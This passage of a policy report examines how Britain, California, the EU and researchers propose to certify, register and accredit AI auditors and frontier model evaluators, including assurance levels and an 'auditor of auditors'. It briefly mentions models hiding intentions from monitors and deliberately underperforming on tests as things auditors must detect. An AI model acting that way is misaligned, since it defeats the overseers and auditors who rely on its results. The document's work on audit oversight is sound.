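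### Why the British government chose to start with professionals

The British government offered some backing in September 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. DSIT estimated that the assurance market employed 12,500 people in Britain and was worth £1.01 billion in 2024. The market's boundaries are unclear. The roadmap refers in one place to more than 524 companies operating in the market and in another to an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms, without reconciling the figures.

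DSIT wanted buyers to be able to recognise good assurance. It compared three ways of helping them and left certification of AI products out of scope.

| Route | What someone would check | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | Whether a person has the necessary skills and qualifications | Firms can show that their staff are competent, and newcomers can see a career path | The scheme needs good training courses and a clear boundary with related occupations |
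| Certify processes | Whether a method, such as a bias audit or a risk assessment, meets a standard | Customers know what to expect from different providers | Methods are still changing, and many providers combine them in their own ways |
| Accredit firms | Whether an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent | Customers can find providers that a national body has checked | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

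The roadmap uses "certification" and "registration" in unusual senses. Certification is mainly a way to develop expertise in a subject, while registration is an assessment of someone's existing skill and experience against a professional standard. The UK Cyber Security Council, whose titles DSIT presents as a model, does what the roadmap calls registration. The other certificates DSIT had in mind include courses such as the AI governance certificate from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

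DSIT chose professionals because it thought this route had the greatest potential to improve quality in the near term. Demand was growing, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals. DSIT considered the market too immature for the other two routes. Certifying a process can also be slow and expensive. Certifying cyber security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided they could not afford it. DSIT thought the most feasible near-term step for assurance firms might be a certificate for the firm's management system.

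DSIT's strongest objection to certifying processes was that it might imply a consensus about best practice where none exists. The same objection applies to certifying people, since a professional standard also has to define good work. Peer assessment has some advantage here because an assessor can ask why a candidate departed from the usual method and accept a good answer, whereas a certified process can't change until someone revises the certificate. But DSIT didn't commit to peer assessment, and a multiple-choice exam would fix the accepted answers just as firmly.

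The Forensic Science Regulator made the opposite choice in 2009. DSIT decided against accrediting firms for now, on practical grounds, and did not address his argument about the employer's influence. That influence may matter less in small specialist firms than in a police laboratory, but a competent auditor could still write a weak report if their employer wants to keep a client happy.

DSIT warned that trying to create a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". It wanted a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first, followed by certification or registration. This order fits CDEI's finding that certification usually comes late.

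Auditing would probably be the first branch to get a certificate, because DSIT considered it relatively mature. It may be more mature than the rest of AI assurance, but two months earlier the auditors in Seville had said they still had to agree on their terms, methods and qualifications, among other things.

### What the Alan Turing Institute found about auditors' skills

To see what a certificate might have to cover, DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study the skills that AI auditors need. According to the UK government's summary, every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector in which the system operates. Auditors must also be able to evaluate both a system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society. Governance auditors rely more on leadership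 and strategy, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

This is much the same split that Desai drew. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks within one scheme, and one of their interviewees suggested different layers for newcomers and experienced auditors. Another said it is hard to write a standard that is general enough to survive changes in AI but precise enough to be meaningful. Separate tracks would help with precision, although someone would have to keep revising those that cover fast-changing areas.

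It is less clear that the study's list of essential knowledge fits frontier evaluators. Someone who tests whether a model can hide its intentions from a monitoring system needs to know a lot about language models and experimental design. Detailed knowledge of compliance would help them much less. If the standard required candidates to know everything on the list, it might fail some of the best technical specialists.

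The study also found that assurance firms trained their auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. Official descriptions of related occupations included many of the right skills but didn't mention AI auditing or explain how to combine those skills. Existing courses in cyber security, data science and internal audit covered parts of the job, but newcomers had no clear route into it. The government's summary doesn't give the number of auditors consulted, so it is hard to know how widely these findings apply.

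In-house training makes a certificate more useful but harder to design. Without a certificate, an auditor who changes jobs has little to show a new employer beyond the previous employer's reputation. But if each firm has taught its own methods, assessors from one firm may mark down candidates from another for doing things differently. A common description of the required skills would give assessors something to refer to other than their own firm's methods.

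### The AI assurance consortium

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which is to write this description. BCS leads the consortium for an initial period of one year, and BCS fellow Emma McGuigan chairs it. According to BCS, the other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute, and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. The trade association techUK leads a separate advisory group for industry.

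BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registering people |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that different kinds of assurance need |
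| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how to make British professional standards work abroad |
| Building the profession | A vision paper, with recommendations on growth and future professionalisation |

The second workstream may produce a register before anyone has a way to test competence. BCS suggests that a professional register is a likely way for people to show that they follow the code of ethics. The skills framework belongs to a different workstream, and the first-year deliverables don't include an assessment against it. By the summer of 2027 an auditor might therefore be able to join a government-backed register by promising to follow the code. A client could easily take the entry as proof of skill, as British forensic physicians feared lawyers would do with CRFP's register. The consortium could reduce that risk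 by stating on each entry that nobody has assessed the person's work.

The choice between certification and registration is formally open, and the fifth workstream is due to consider it, but several members have a stake in the outcome. BCS had campaigned for registration. Its chief executive, Sharron Gunn, who is also the consortium's vice-chair, said its duty was to create a profession that would "ultimately" hold world-class registrations and certifications. UKAS could accredit the certifying bodies. BSI already sells an algorithm auditing service, so its own staff might need whatever title emerges. These organisations do know how to run such schemes, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the independent experts have less to gain. Groves, who represents the institute in the consortium's launch announcement, had co-written the paper that warned of capture by organisations with other priorities.

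techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for an event on 28 September, reported that the consortium was still working on the code, the skills framework and the map of information requirements. It also said that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The organisers planned to compare the emerging framework with practitioners' experience at work. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire their external auditors about six months before the consortium's first year ends.

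Even a successful British scheme might not cover those auditors' work well, because the consortium is responsible for the whole assurance market, including people who check AI used in banks, hospitals, schools and the justice system. Frontier evaluation is a small part of that market, and none of the specialist organisations that test frontier models for OpenAI and Anthropic is a core member of the consortium.

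The government deals with frontier systems mainly through other bodies. DSIT says the consortium has a broad task, while its AI Security Institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI. DSIT also promised an £11 million fund for new ways to assess highly capable systems, with applications due to open in spring 2026. The September event notice still described the fund as opening for applications, so it may be delayed. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) assigns the related work on measurement to the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute. Better measurement would also let assessors compare a candidate's results with those from an accepted method.

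Some of the consortium's work could still be useful for frontier evaluators. A code of ethics could apply to them with few changes, and a list of the information an auditor needs would help them argue for more access when a developer offers too little. The skills framework would need a specialism for frontier evaluation, written by people who do that work. DSIT has described auditing as one possible specialism within the profession, but has not proposed a separate one for testing frontier models.

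## How California and other governments define a qualified AI auditor

Britain's consortium may create a register of AI assurance professionals before anyone can test their competence. California has already legislated for a compulsory register, also without a way to test competence. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), made California the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates the register, and Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) creates a higher, voluntary status for organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that Californians cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework". Neither law requires a developer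 to have an audit, although the headline suggests otherwise.

### Who must register under AB 1405

Under the final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), any individual, partnership or company that examines AI systems for a third party is an AI auditor. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law.

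This definition fits auditors better than evaluators. An earlier California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Someone who checked whether Anthropic had followed its framework would probably need to register, but someone who tested whether an Anthropic model could deceive its developer might not, because they would be examining the model and not the company's controls. The distinction will be less clear if the framework commits Anthropic to running such a test.

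To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the state's Government Operations Agency:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

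The last item could be the most useful to buyers, who would learn a lot from an honest account of why an evaluation firm trusts its own tests. But the auditor may redact trade secrets, and an auditor that makes no claims about its methods has nothing to explain.

From 2029 this registration will work like a licence, yet the law lists no grounds for rejecting an applicant for lack of skill. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not an endorsement, which should reduce the confusion that British forensic physicians feared from CRFP's register. However, auditors must display their registration number on all their advertising, and the law doesn't require the disclaimer there.

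### What registered auditors must do

AB 1405 has stricter rules for how auditors behave than for who can become one. An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might count if Accenture wanted to conduct a covered audit of Anthropic. Auditors also may not evaluate anything they materially designed, developed or operated for the client.

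Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. A firm also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client that involved material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. A former OpenAI employee who had built its monitoring system would have to wait a year before auditing that system, but could audit the company's biosecurity controls immediately.

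Earlier versions of the bill went further, barring auditors from joining a client within 12 months of completing its audit. One version also barred them from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, whatever their job there. Under the final law, an auditor could accept a job with the client the day after finishing the audit. An auditor who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be lenient with the client, even if they never ask for one. But the broader bars would have excluded more of the few people who know how frontier developers work.

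The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so this requirement will not constrain frontier evaluators much until such standards exist. The audit report must set out the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each fault, and whether the client kept to its own safety standards. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. Describing these limitations would help outsiders judge how much weight to give the conclusions, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the client.

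Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an assessor reviewing a candidate's disputed audit could request them. The client's confidentiality terms could still prevent the auditor from sharing them.

The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. It must first explain its reasons and give the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The law sets no fines of its own, but removal would be a serious penalty because the auditor could no longer conduct covered audits, whereas experts whom CRFP removed could keep testifying. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so.

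Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants and accounting firms count as meeting the law's rules on independence and reports if they follow their profession's own standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates violations by accountants in good standing.

### How SB 813 selects independent verification organisations

SB 813 makes the Government Operations Agency responsible for designating independent verification organisations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit the qualifications that demonstrate its competence, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check its application.

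The agency writes the detailed criteria. It must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify suitable ways to measure them. It must also consider whether the applicant employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest, and remains independent of the companies it assesses. The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help shape the criteria for their own auditors. This is uncomfortable, but many of the people who understand frontier systems work for developers.

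The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

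In principle, the agency could therefore act against an organisation for incompetent work, but it might struggle to detect it. Designated organisations must report annually on their methods, governance and funding, but SB 813 does not require them to submit a sample of finished audits. The NCSC, by contrast, can call for the reports of penetration-testing companies in its CHECK scheme.

Developers' main incentive to use a designated organisation is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor has examined it under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq says this suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but that the exact meaning is unclear.

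A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill with an AI Standards and Safety Commission, under which organisations could assess systems against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on 24 August removed both. The next day, the Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI, welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill. It objected that the bill does not require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods.

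This is a fair description of the law, although the alliance's members have an interest in discouraging audits. The alliance's remedies would be hard to apply to frontier evaluation, because a required track record would exclude able newcomers and DSIT found few suitable standards for accrediting AI assurance firms. The alliance also welcomed the removal of the state's planned safety standards, which verifiers could have measured systems against.

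### Where a peer-assessed certificate could fit

Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 includes a test of an individual's competence. AB 1405 provides for publishing the certificates an auditor lists, but it does not distinguish those earned by multiple-choice examination from those based on a review of the holder's work. It does require the people assigned to an audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge, skills and abilities, including specialised expertise. The firm decides whether they do, at least until someone complains. SB 813 involves a judgement of the organisation's competence, and the organisation can keep its designation even if its best evaluators leave.

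The exemption for accountants widens this gap because it also covers the rule on team competence. An accounting firm can satisfy that rule by following its profession's standards, which require competence in general terms. A complaint that the firm's team didn't know how to test a frontier model would go to a board that licenses accountants.

California could add a peer-assessed certificate to its rules without a new law, because AB 1405 allows the agency to adopt further professional standards on competence. The agency could, for instance, require at least one certified person for each specialism within an audit's scope, much as CHECK requires a titled team leader. Unless the legislature changed the exemption for accounting firms, it would probably cover this requirement too.

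The certificate would be easier to introduce under SB 813. The agency could accept it as one way for an organisation to show sufficient technical expertise, so its staff would not have to judge whether an applicant's biologists or penetration testers are competent. The certificate should not be the only way, at least at first. If only 20 people held it, the certifying body would in effect decide which organisations California could designate, and its founding cohort would probably work for some of those organisations.

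### The faster timetable and the November report

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward parts of both laws.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for independent verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

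Mondaq gives the registry's new deadline as May in one passage and December in another. December is more likely, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also gives December. A certifying body that wanted the state's criteria to mention its certificate would have until about spring 2027 to argue for that. No such certificate for frontier evaluators exists yet.

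The order also commissioned recommendations on stronger rules, and TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals under consideration. One would require frontier companies to embed a designated verification organisation in their offices. Another would have the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified under standards that such an organisation considered adequate. The verifier's competence would matter even more under the second proposal, because the verifier would choose its own standards.

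The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the state's emergency services office and outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names four of the experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor.

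The report recommends replacing the voluntary designation with a licence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state could revoke the licence of any organisation that did not maintain enough independence or technical expertise. A firm that lost its specialists might therefore lose its licence, which would give it a reason to keep its staff's certificates up to date.

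The published accounts of embedded evaluators describe independent testing of developers throughout training, development and deployment. The licensed organisations would assess developers continually, with sufficient access to their models, and give regulators unredacted findings. Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters mentions a requirement to work on site, and an organisation could probably do much of this work remotely if it had the right access. The duty to report directly to regulators may matter more than where evaluators work. Under AB 1405, by contrast, an auditor need only report to the client.

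The report proposes that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones. The licensed organisations would then turn those standards into tests, which would leave these auditors to judge much of what makes an audit adequate. For example, if the state required developers to prevent their models from giving serious help to an amateur making a virus, the auditor would still have to decide how much help was serious, how hard to try to get past the safeguards, and when a negative result was convincing.

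None of this is binding. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, notes that the recommendations were going to a legislature due to return on 7 December, and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow through. In the statement CalMatters quotes, however, Becerra promised quick action on incident reports and shutdown powers but did not mention licences for auditors.

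### Illinois, the European Union and the joint statement

California has regulated auditors before requiring audits. By contrast, Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, a year before California bars unregistered auditors. An audit done only to satisfy Illinois law would apparently not require registration in California, because AB 1405 concerns compliance with California law.

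The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for qualified independent external evaluators to test the models that pose the greatest risks. Its wording suits frontier evaluation better than California's definition of a covered audit, because it refers to people who evaluate the model itself. But the developer finds and appoints the evaluators, and the code allows it to go without them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. A recognised certificate would make that claim easier to check, because the European authorities could ask whether the developer had approached certificate holders.

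Words such as "independent" and "qualified" can be too weak if nobody specifies what counts as proof. This matters more when audits are compulsory, because a developer that only wants to comply has little reason to look for a demanding auditor. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is legally required. Bauer-Kahan worried more about companies that test their models for show, and thought strong legal requirements could prevent this. Both could be right if the law describes an adequate audit in enough detail to make the minimum worthwhile.

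In 2026, nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies to follow its guidelines. But O'Shaughnessy thought an international framework would be very hard to create until the United States had its own. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Without shared rules on qualifications, an evaluator might have to prove the same skills separately in California, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

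### The case for licensed verifiers and the credit rating objection

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, is one of the main advocates of licensed verification. Keller Scholl describes Freedman's scheme in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license organisations to check for them. Developers could choose to get a certificate from one of these organisations in return for partial protection from some kinds of liability. An organisation that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

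Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and technical organisations would test whether a particular system met that limit. Competition between these organisations is also supposed to improve the science of measuring safety. This division is attractive because a legislature would not have to rewrite the law whenever someone invented a better test. Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023, so California's panel included one of the idea's originators.

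Scholl, a policy analyst, replies that the credit rating agencies had government approval too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate them. If an agency employee doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Agencies that refused to give a top rating lost business immediately, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, so the ratings stopped matching the real risks.

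Scholl thinks that AI verifiers would face the same incentives and would do the least that the government's rules allowed, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Their clients' customers might not object, because much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on others. Some might even see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. People who buy a building, by contrast, usually want strict fire standards because they don't want it to burn down. Scholl also doubts that fines would help much, since the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000.

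Under SB 813, a developer may pay a designated organisation reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. This guards against the crudest version of the problem, but the developer can still hire a different organisation next time. In Scholl's account, clients' ability to switch made the rating agencies compliant. In accounting, too, firms that received bad peer reviews often changed reviewers.

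Freedman's scheme addresses this by letting the state revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but whether that threat works depends on how soon the state discovers the leniency. If it learns about a poor evaluation only after a catastrophe, the verifier could profit from leniency for years, as the agencies did. The state could find out earlier by paying a second team to repeat some evaluations, but neither SB 813 nor the published accounts of the November report provide for this.

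Better credentials would not have solved the problem Scholl describes, because in his example the agency's employee recognises the risky package and the bank goes elsewhere. A certificate might help if its holder had to sign each report personally and could lose the certificate for signing a misleading one. The evaluator would then have something at stake besides the employer's next contract. AB 1405 requires the auditor to sign a statement that it followed the law, but the auditor can be a corporation.

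### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The simplest way to stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers is to stop letting developers choose them. Scholl notes that reformers proposed random assignment for credit ratings, but he objects that using it for AI verification would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the work. He may overstate this. The state could send more work to organisations whose earlier evaluations had proved most reliable, so that they would compete to build a good record rather than to please developers. However, the state would need a way to compare their work, and there may be too few organisations in each specialism to give it much choice.

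The November report takes up part of this idea by recommending that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own. The month before, Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers they hoped to work with again. State assignment would reduce that pressure, but some would remain if the developer still decided how much access to give. Officials would also need to know which auditors could do which jobs. A 500-word registry description would be a poor guide, and a certificate in a named specialism would be much better.

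Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has also endorsed this idea. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published in September, argued that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they have chosen, and proposed a single body to accredit evaluators, fund them and keep them independent.

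A common fund would make evaluators less likely to lose a client over a harsh report. It would need a fixed levy or a long-term commitment, because the accounting firms that paid for the Public Oversight Board could refuse to fund checks they disliked. A single body that handled both accreditation and funding would be efficient but would have great power over a small occupation. An evaluator it refused to accredit would lose both the credential and the main source of work, so the body would need an independent appeals process.

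California's report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, so the surcharge would not separate auditors from their clients. It might slightly discourage thorough audits, since a company that paid for more work would also pay a larger surcharge.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September proposing that developers keep paying for evaluations but have limited control over them. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Companies would give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, so if one group were lenient, another might contradict it. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. This would be an informal kind of peer assessment, and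 would give assessors in a formal scheme much more material to review.

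## The proposal to accredit frontier AI auditors

Under California's November report, the state could revoke an organisation's licence for lacking technical expertise, but someone would still have to decide who has that expertise. The fullest proposal for frontier AI is a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, which recommends a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program and a new body to oversee auditors.

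Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before starting AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. The paper has 47 co-authors, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose as its evaluators. The programme would therefore govern some of the people who helped propose it. According to the paper, not all of its co-authors endorse every claim.

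### What the programme would certify

The foundation tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialisms. The paper suggests capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), control (whether safeguards would hold if it did not), information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Clients could see from the endorsements which skills an auditor had demonstrated. A biosecurity endorsement, for example, would not show that a biologist could judge a system for monitoring AI agents.

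The recommendation calls for "tiered certifications" but describes only the foundation tier. It has no equivalent of Britain's Chartered title for the lead auditor, who runs the whole audit. This is odd because the paper gives lead auditors the most difficult job. They coordinate the specialists, take responsibility for the conclusions, and must avoid what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company gives a misleading picture of the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a developer's main product is well controlled but never learn that the developer's staff use a riskier model internally. None of the suggested endorsements would show that an auditor knew to ask about that model.

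Organisations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and their systems for managing quality. This combines two routes that the British government treated as alternatives. It also partly answers the Forensic Science Regulator's argument that competence depends on the employer as well as the individual. However, the recommendation doesn't specify how many certified people an organisation would need or what would happen if they left.

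People without a certificate could still take limited roles in an audit, such as technical analysis. This would let newcomers learn on the job and would avoid shutting out the academics the proposal is meant to recruit. But a certified auditor might sign an analysis that only an uncertified colleague understood. In discussing conflicts of interest, the paper raises a similar worry that a lead auditor might act as a "front" for a subcontractor who did all the work. It cites evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, which would make them responsible for the analysis but wouldn't help them spot mistakes in it.

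Auditors would also need a reason to apply, since few British forensic practitioners joined a voluntary register unless a large employer pushed them. Under the paper's recommendations, governments could require accredited auditors before buying AI for health or defence. The paper also recommends carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, because developers can afford lawsuits much more easily than audit firms can. If a certificate helped auditors qualify for that protection, they might value the protection more than the title.

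### The skills each assurance level demands

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. Auditors at the lower levels accept much of what the company says, while those at the highest must be able to detect deliberate deception. The paper describes the methods and kinds of auditor for each level, and the skills in the table follow from those methods. It calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

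| Level | Length and cost | What auditors do | Main skills required | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Test one system, read selected documents, interview key staff | Drawing out dangerous capabilities; knowledge of fields such as biology or hacking | One organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Repeat some of the developer's tests, attack its safeguards, compare written policy with practice | Experimental design, adversarial testing, interviewing, tracing records | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors |
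| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Monitor models, major decisions and the use of computing power | Analysis of models' internal workings, accounting for computing power, judging a company's safety culture | Several accredited auditors |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verify hardware and logs, inspect sites without warning | Cryptography, hardware security, detecting organised deception | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |

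The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Accreditation starts at AAL-2, and auditors at AAL-1 need only lighter safeguards on independence, so uncertified evaluators could continue to do much of the current work.

AAL-2 seems the right place to start because the auditor's job changes at that level. An evaluator using a model's ordinary interface can report that a three-week test found no serious hacking ability. At AAL-2, the auditor also has to find out whether the developer reported only its best results, whether the model deliberately did badly on a test, and whether customers are using the version the auditor examined. This requires both technical and assurance skills, and Desai doubted that either background alone provides both.

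The suggested endorsements fit AAL-1 and AAL-2 fairly well, but they don't cover computing hardware or cryptography, which AAL-4 depends on. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, though both dates were uncertain. The list is only illustrative and would be easy to extend, but finding people who could judge candidates in the new subjects would take longer.

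The levels could also give the programme the higher tiers it lacks, though the paper does not propose this. A certificate might state the highest level at which its holder may lead an audit, so someone good at testing single models would need further assessment before leading a company-wide investigation.

### The auditor of auditors

Under the proposal, policymakers would create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). PCAOB inspections appear to have improved some audits but given clients little information about which auditors were good. The new body would write baseline standards for auditors, inspect their work and accredit them. It could also withdraw credentials, fine auditors and refer serious violations to enforcement authorities. A government would have final approval over its standards. As a private body, it could pay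 more than the civil service, which would help it compete with AI companies for specialists.

Several safeguards are meant to stop a government or an industry from capturing the body. More than one government could appoint and remove board members, and people from outside both AI and auditing would have significant representation. The body would also draw funding from varied sources and publish its rules on conflicts of interest.

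These safeguards would make the body harder for a single government to abolish, a threat the PCAOB faced in 2025. They protect its funding less well, because the recommendation does not include a compulsory levy. Voluntary donors with similar interests could refuse to fund unwelcome checks, as the accounting firms did with the Public Oversight Board. Outside board members would help represent the public, but they would depend on technical staff to tell them whether an auditor had tested a system poorly. Many of those staff would presumably come from the organisations they inspected.

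The paper suggests studying whether audit quality can be judged by having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat the audit. Based on the paper's cost estimates, repeating one AAL-2 audit could cost $1 million or more, so the body could probably afford to repeat only a small sample.

The system might also have changed by the time the second team arrived. The paper warns that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, since a developer may alter a filter or give a model a new tool. If the two teams disagreed, the body would need to know whether one had made a mistake or both had correctly described different systems. The developer would therefore have to preserve the original version and its settings. Interviews are harder to repeat, because staff would know what the first team had asked and concluded.

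The paper also recommends measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would be cheaper to check. The body could give several auditors the file from a finished audit and compare their conclusions. This would expose unreliable judgement, but not a failure to collect the right evidence.

### Who would assess the candidates

The recommendation doesn't say who would assess candidates or how. It also sets no pass mark, renewal period or route of appeal.

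The paper also leaves unclear who would run the programme. It says the "AI evaluation ecosystem" should establish it but gives the oversight body the power to accredit auditors. Evaluators might start the programme and hand it over once the law created that body. According to the paper, legislation will take time, so evaluators could issue the first certificates themselves, regulating their own occupation.

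Peer assessment could fill much of this gap. The paper does not propose it, but several of its other recommendations would make it practical. An examination would suit the foundation tier. For an endorsement, practitioners in that specialism could read an audit the candidate had worked on and question the candidate about it. The paper recommends that auditors record their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to reproduce their work. An assessor could learn much more from such records than from the half-page accounts that candidates write for British cyber security titles.

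Confidentiality would still be an obstacle. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive unredacted audit reports and could inspect the audit itself, so it might be able to share the relevant parts with assessors it had vetted. At lower levels, the audit contract would need a clause like CHECK's.

The limited roles for uncertified people could also become a route to certification. A candidate might analyse a model under a certified lead auditor, who would report on the candidate's work, much as supervisors do under ISO/IEC 42006. An assessor from another organisation could then examine the same work.

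Re-performing audits would then provide a check on the assessors. If audits led by certified people failed re-performance as often as other audits, the assessors were probably rewarding the wrong things. Because so few audits would be repeated, it could take years to collect enough cases to tell.

Endorsements should also expire quickly. The paper argues that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the system changes materially, but it doesn't apply this idea in its recommendation on certifying people. An auditor who earned a control endorsement by testing one generation of monitoring systems may know little about the next. Even the three-year limit on British penetration testers' examinations could be too long.

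European regulators may supply part of the standard. The EU AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of people who evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

Other proposals deal mostly with the conditions under which evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the result. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist helps readers see whether an evaluation met the conditions.

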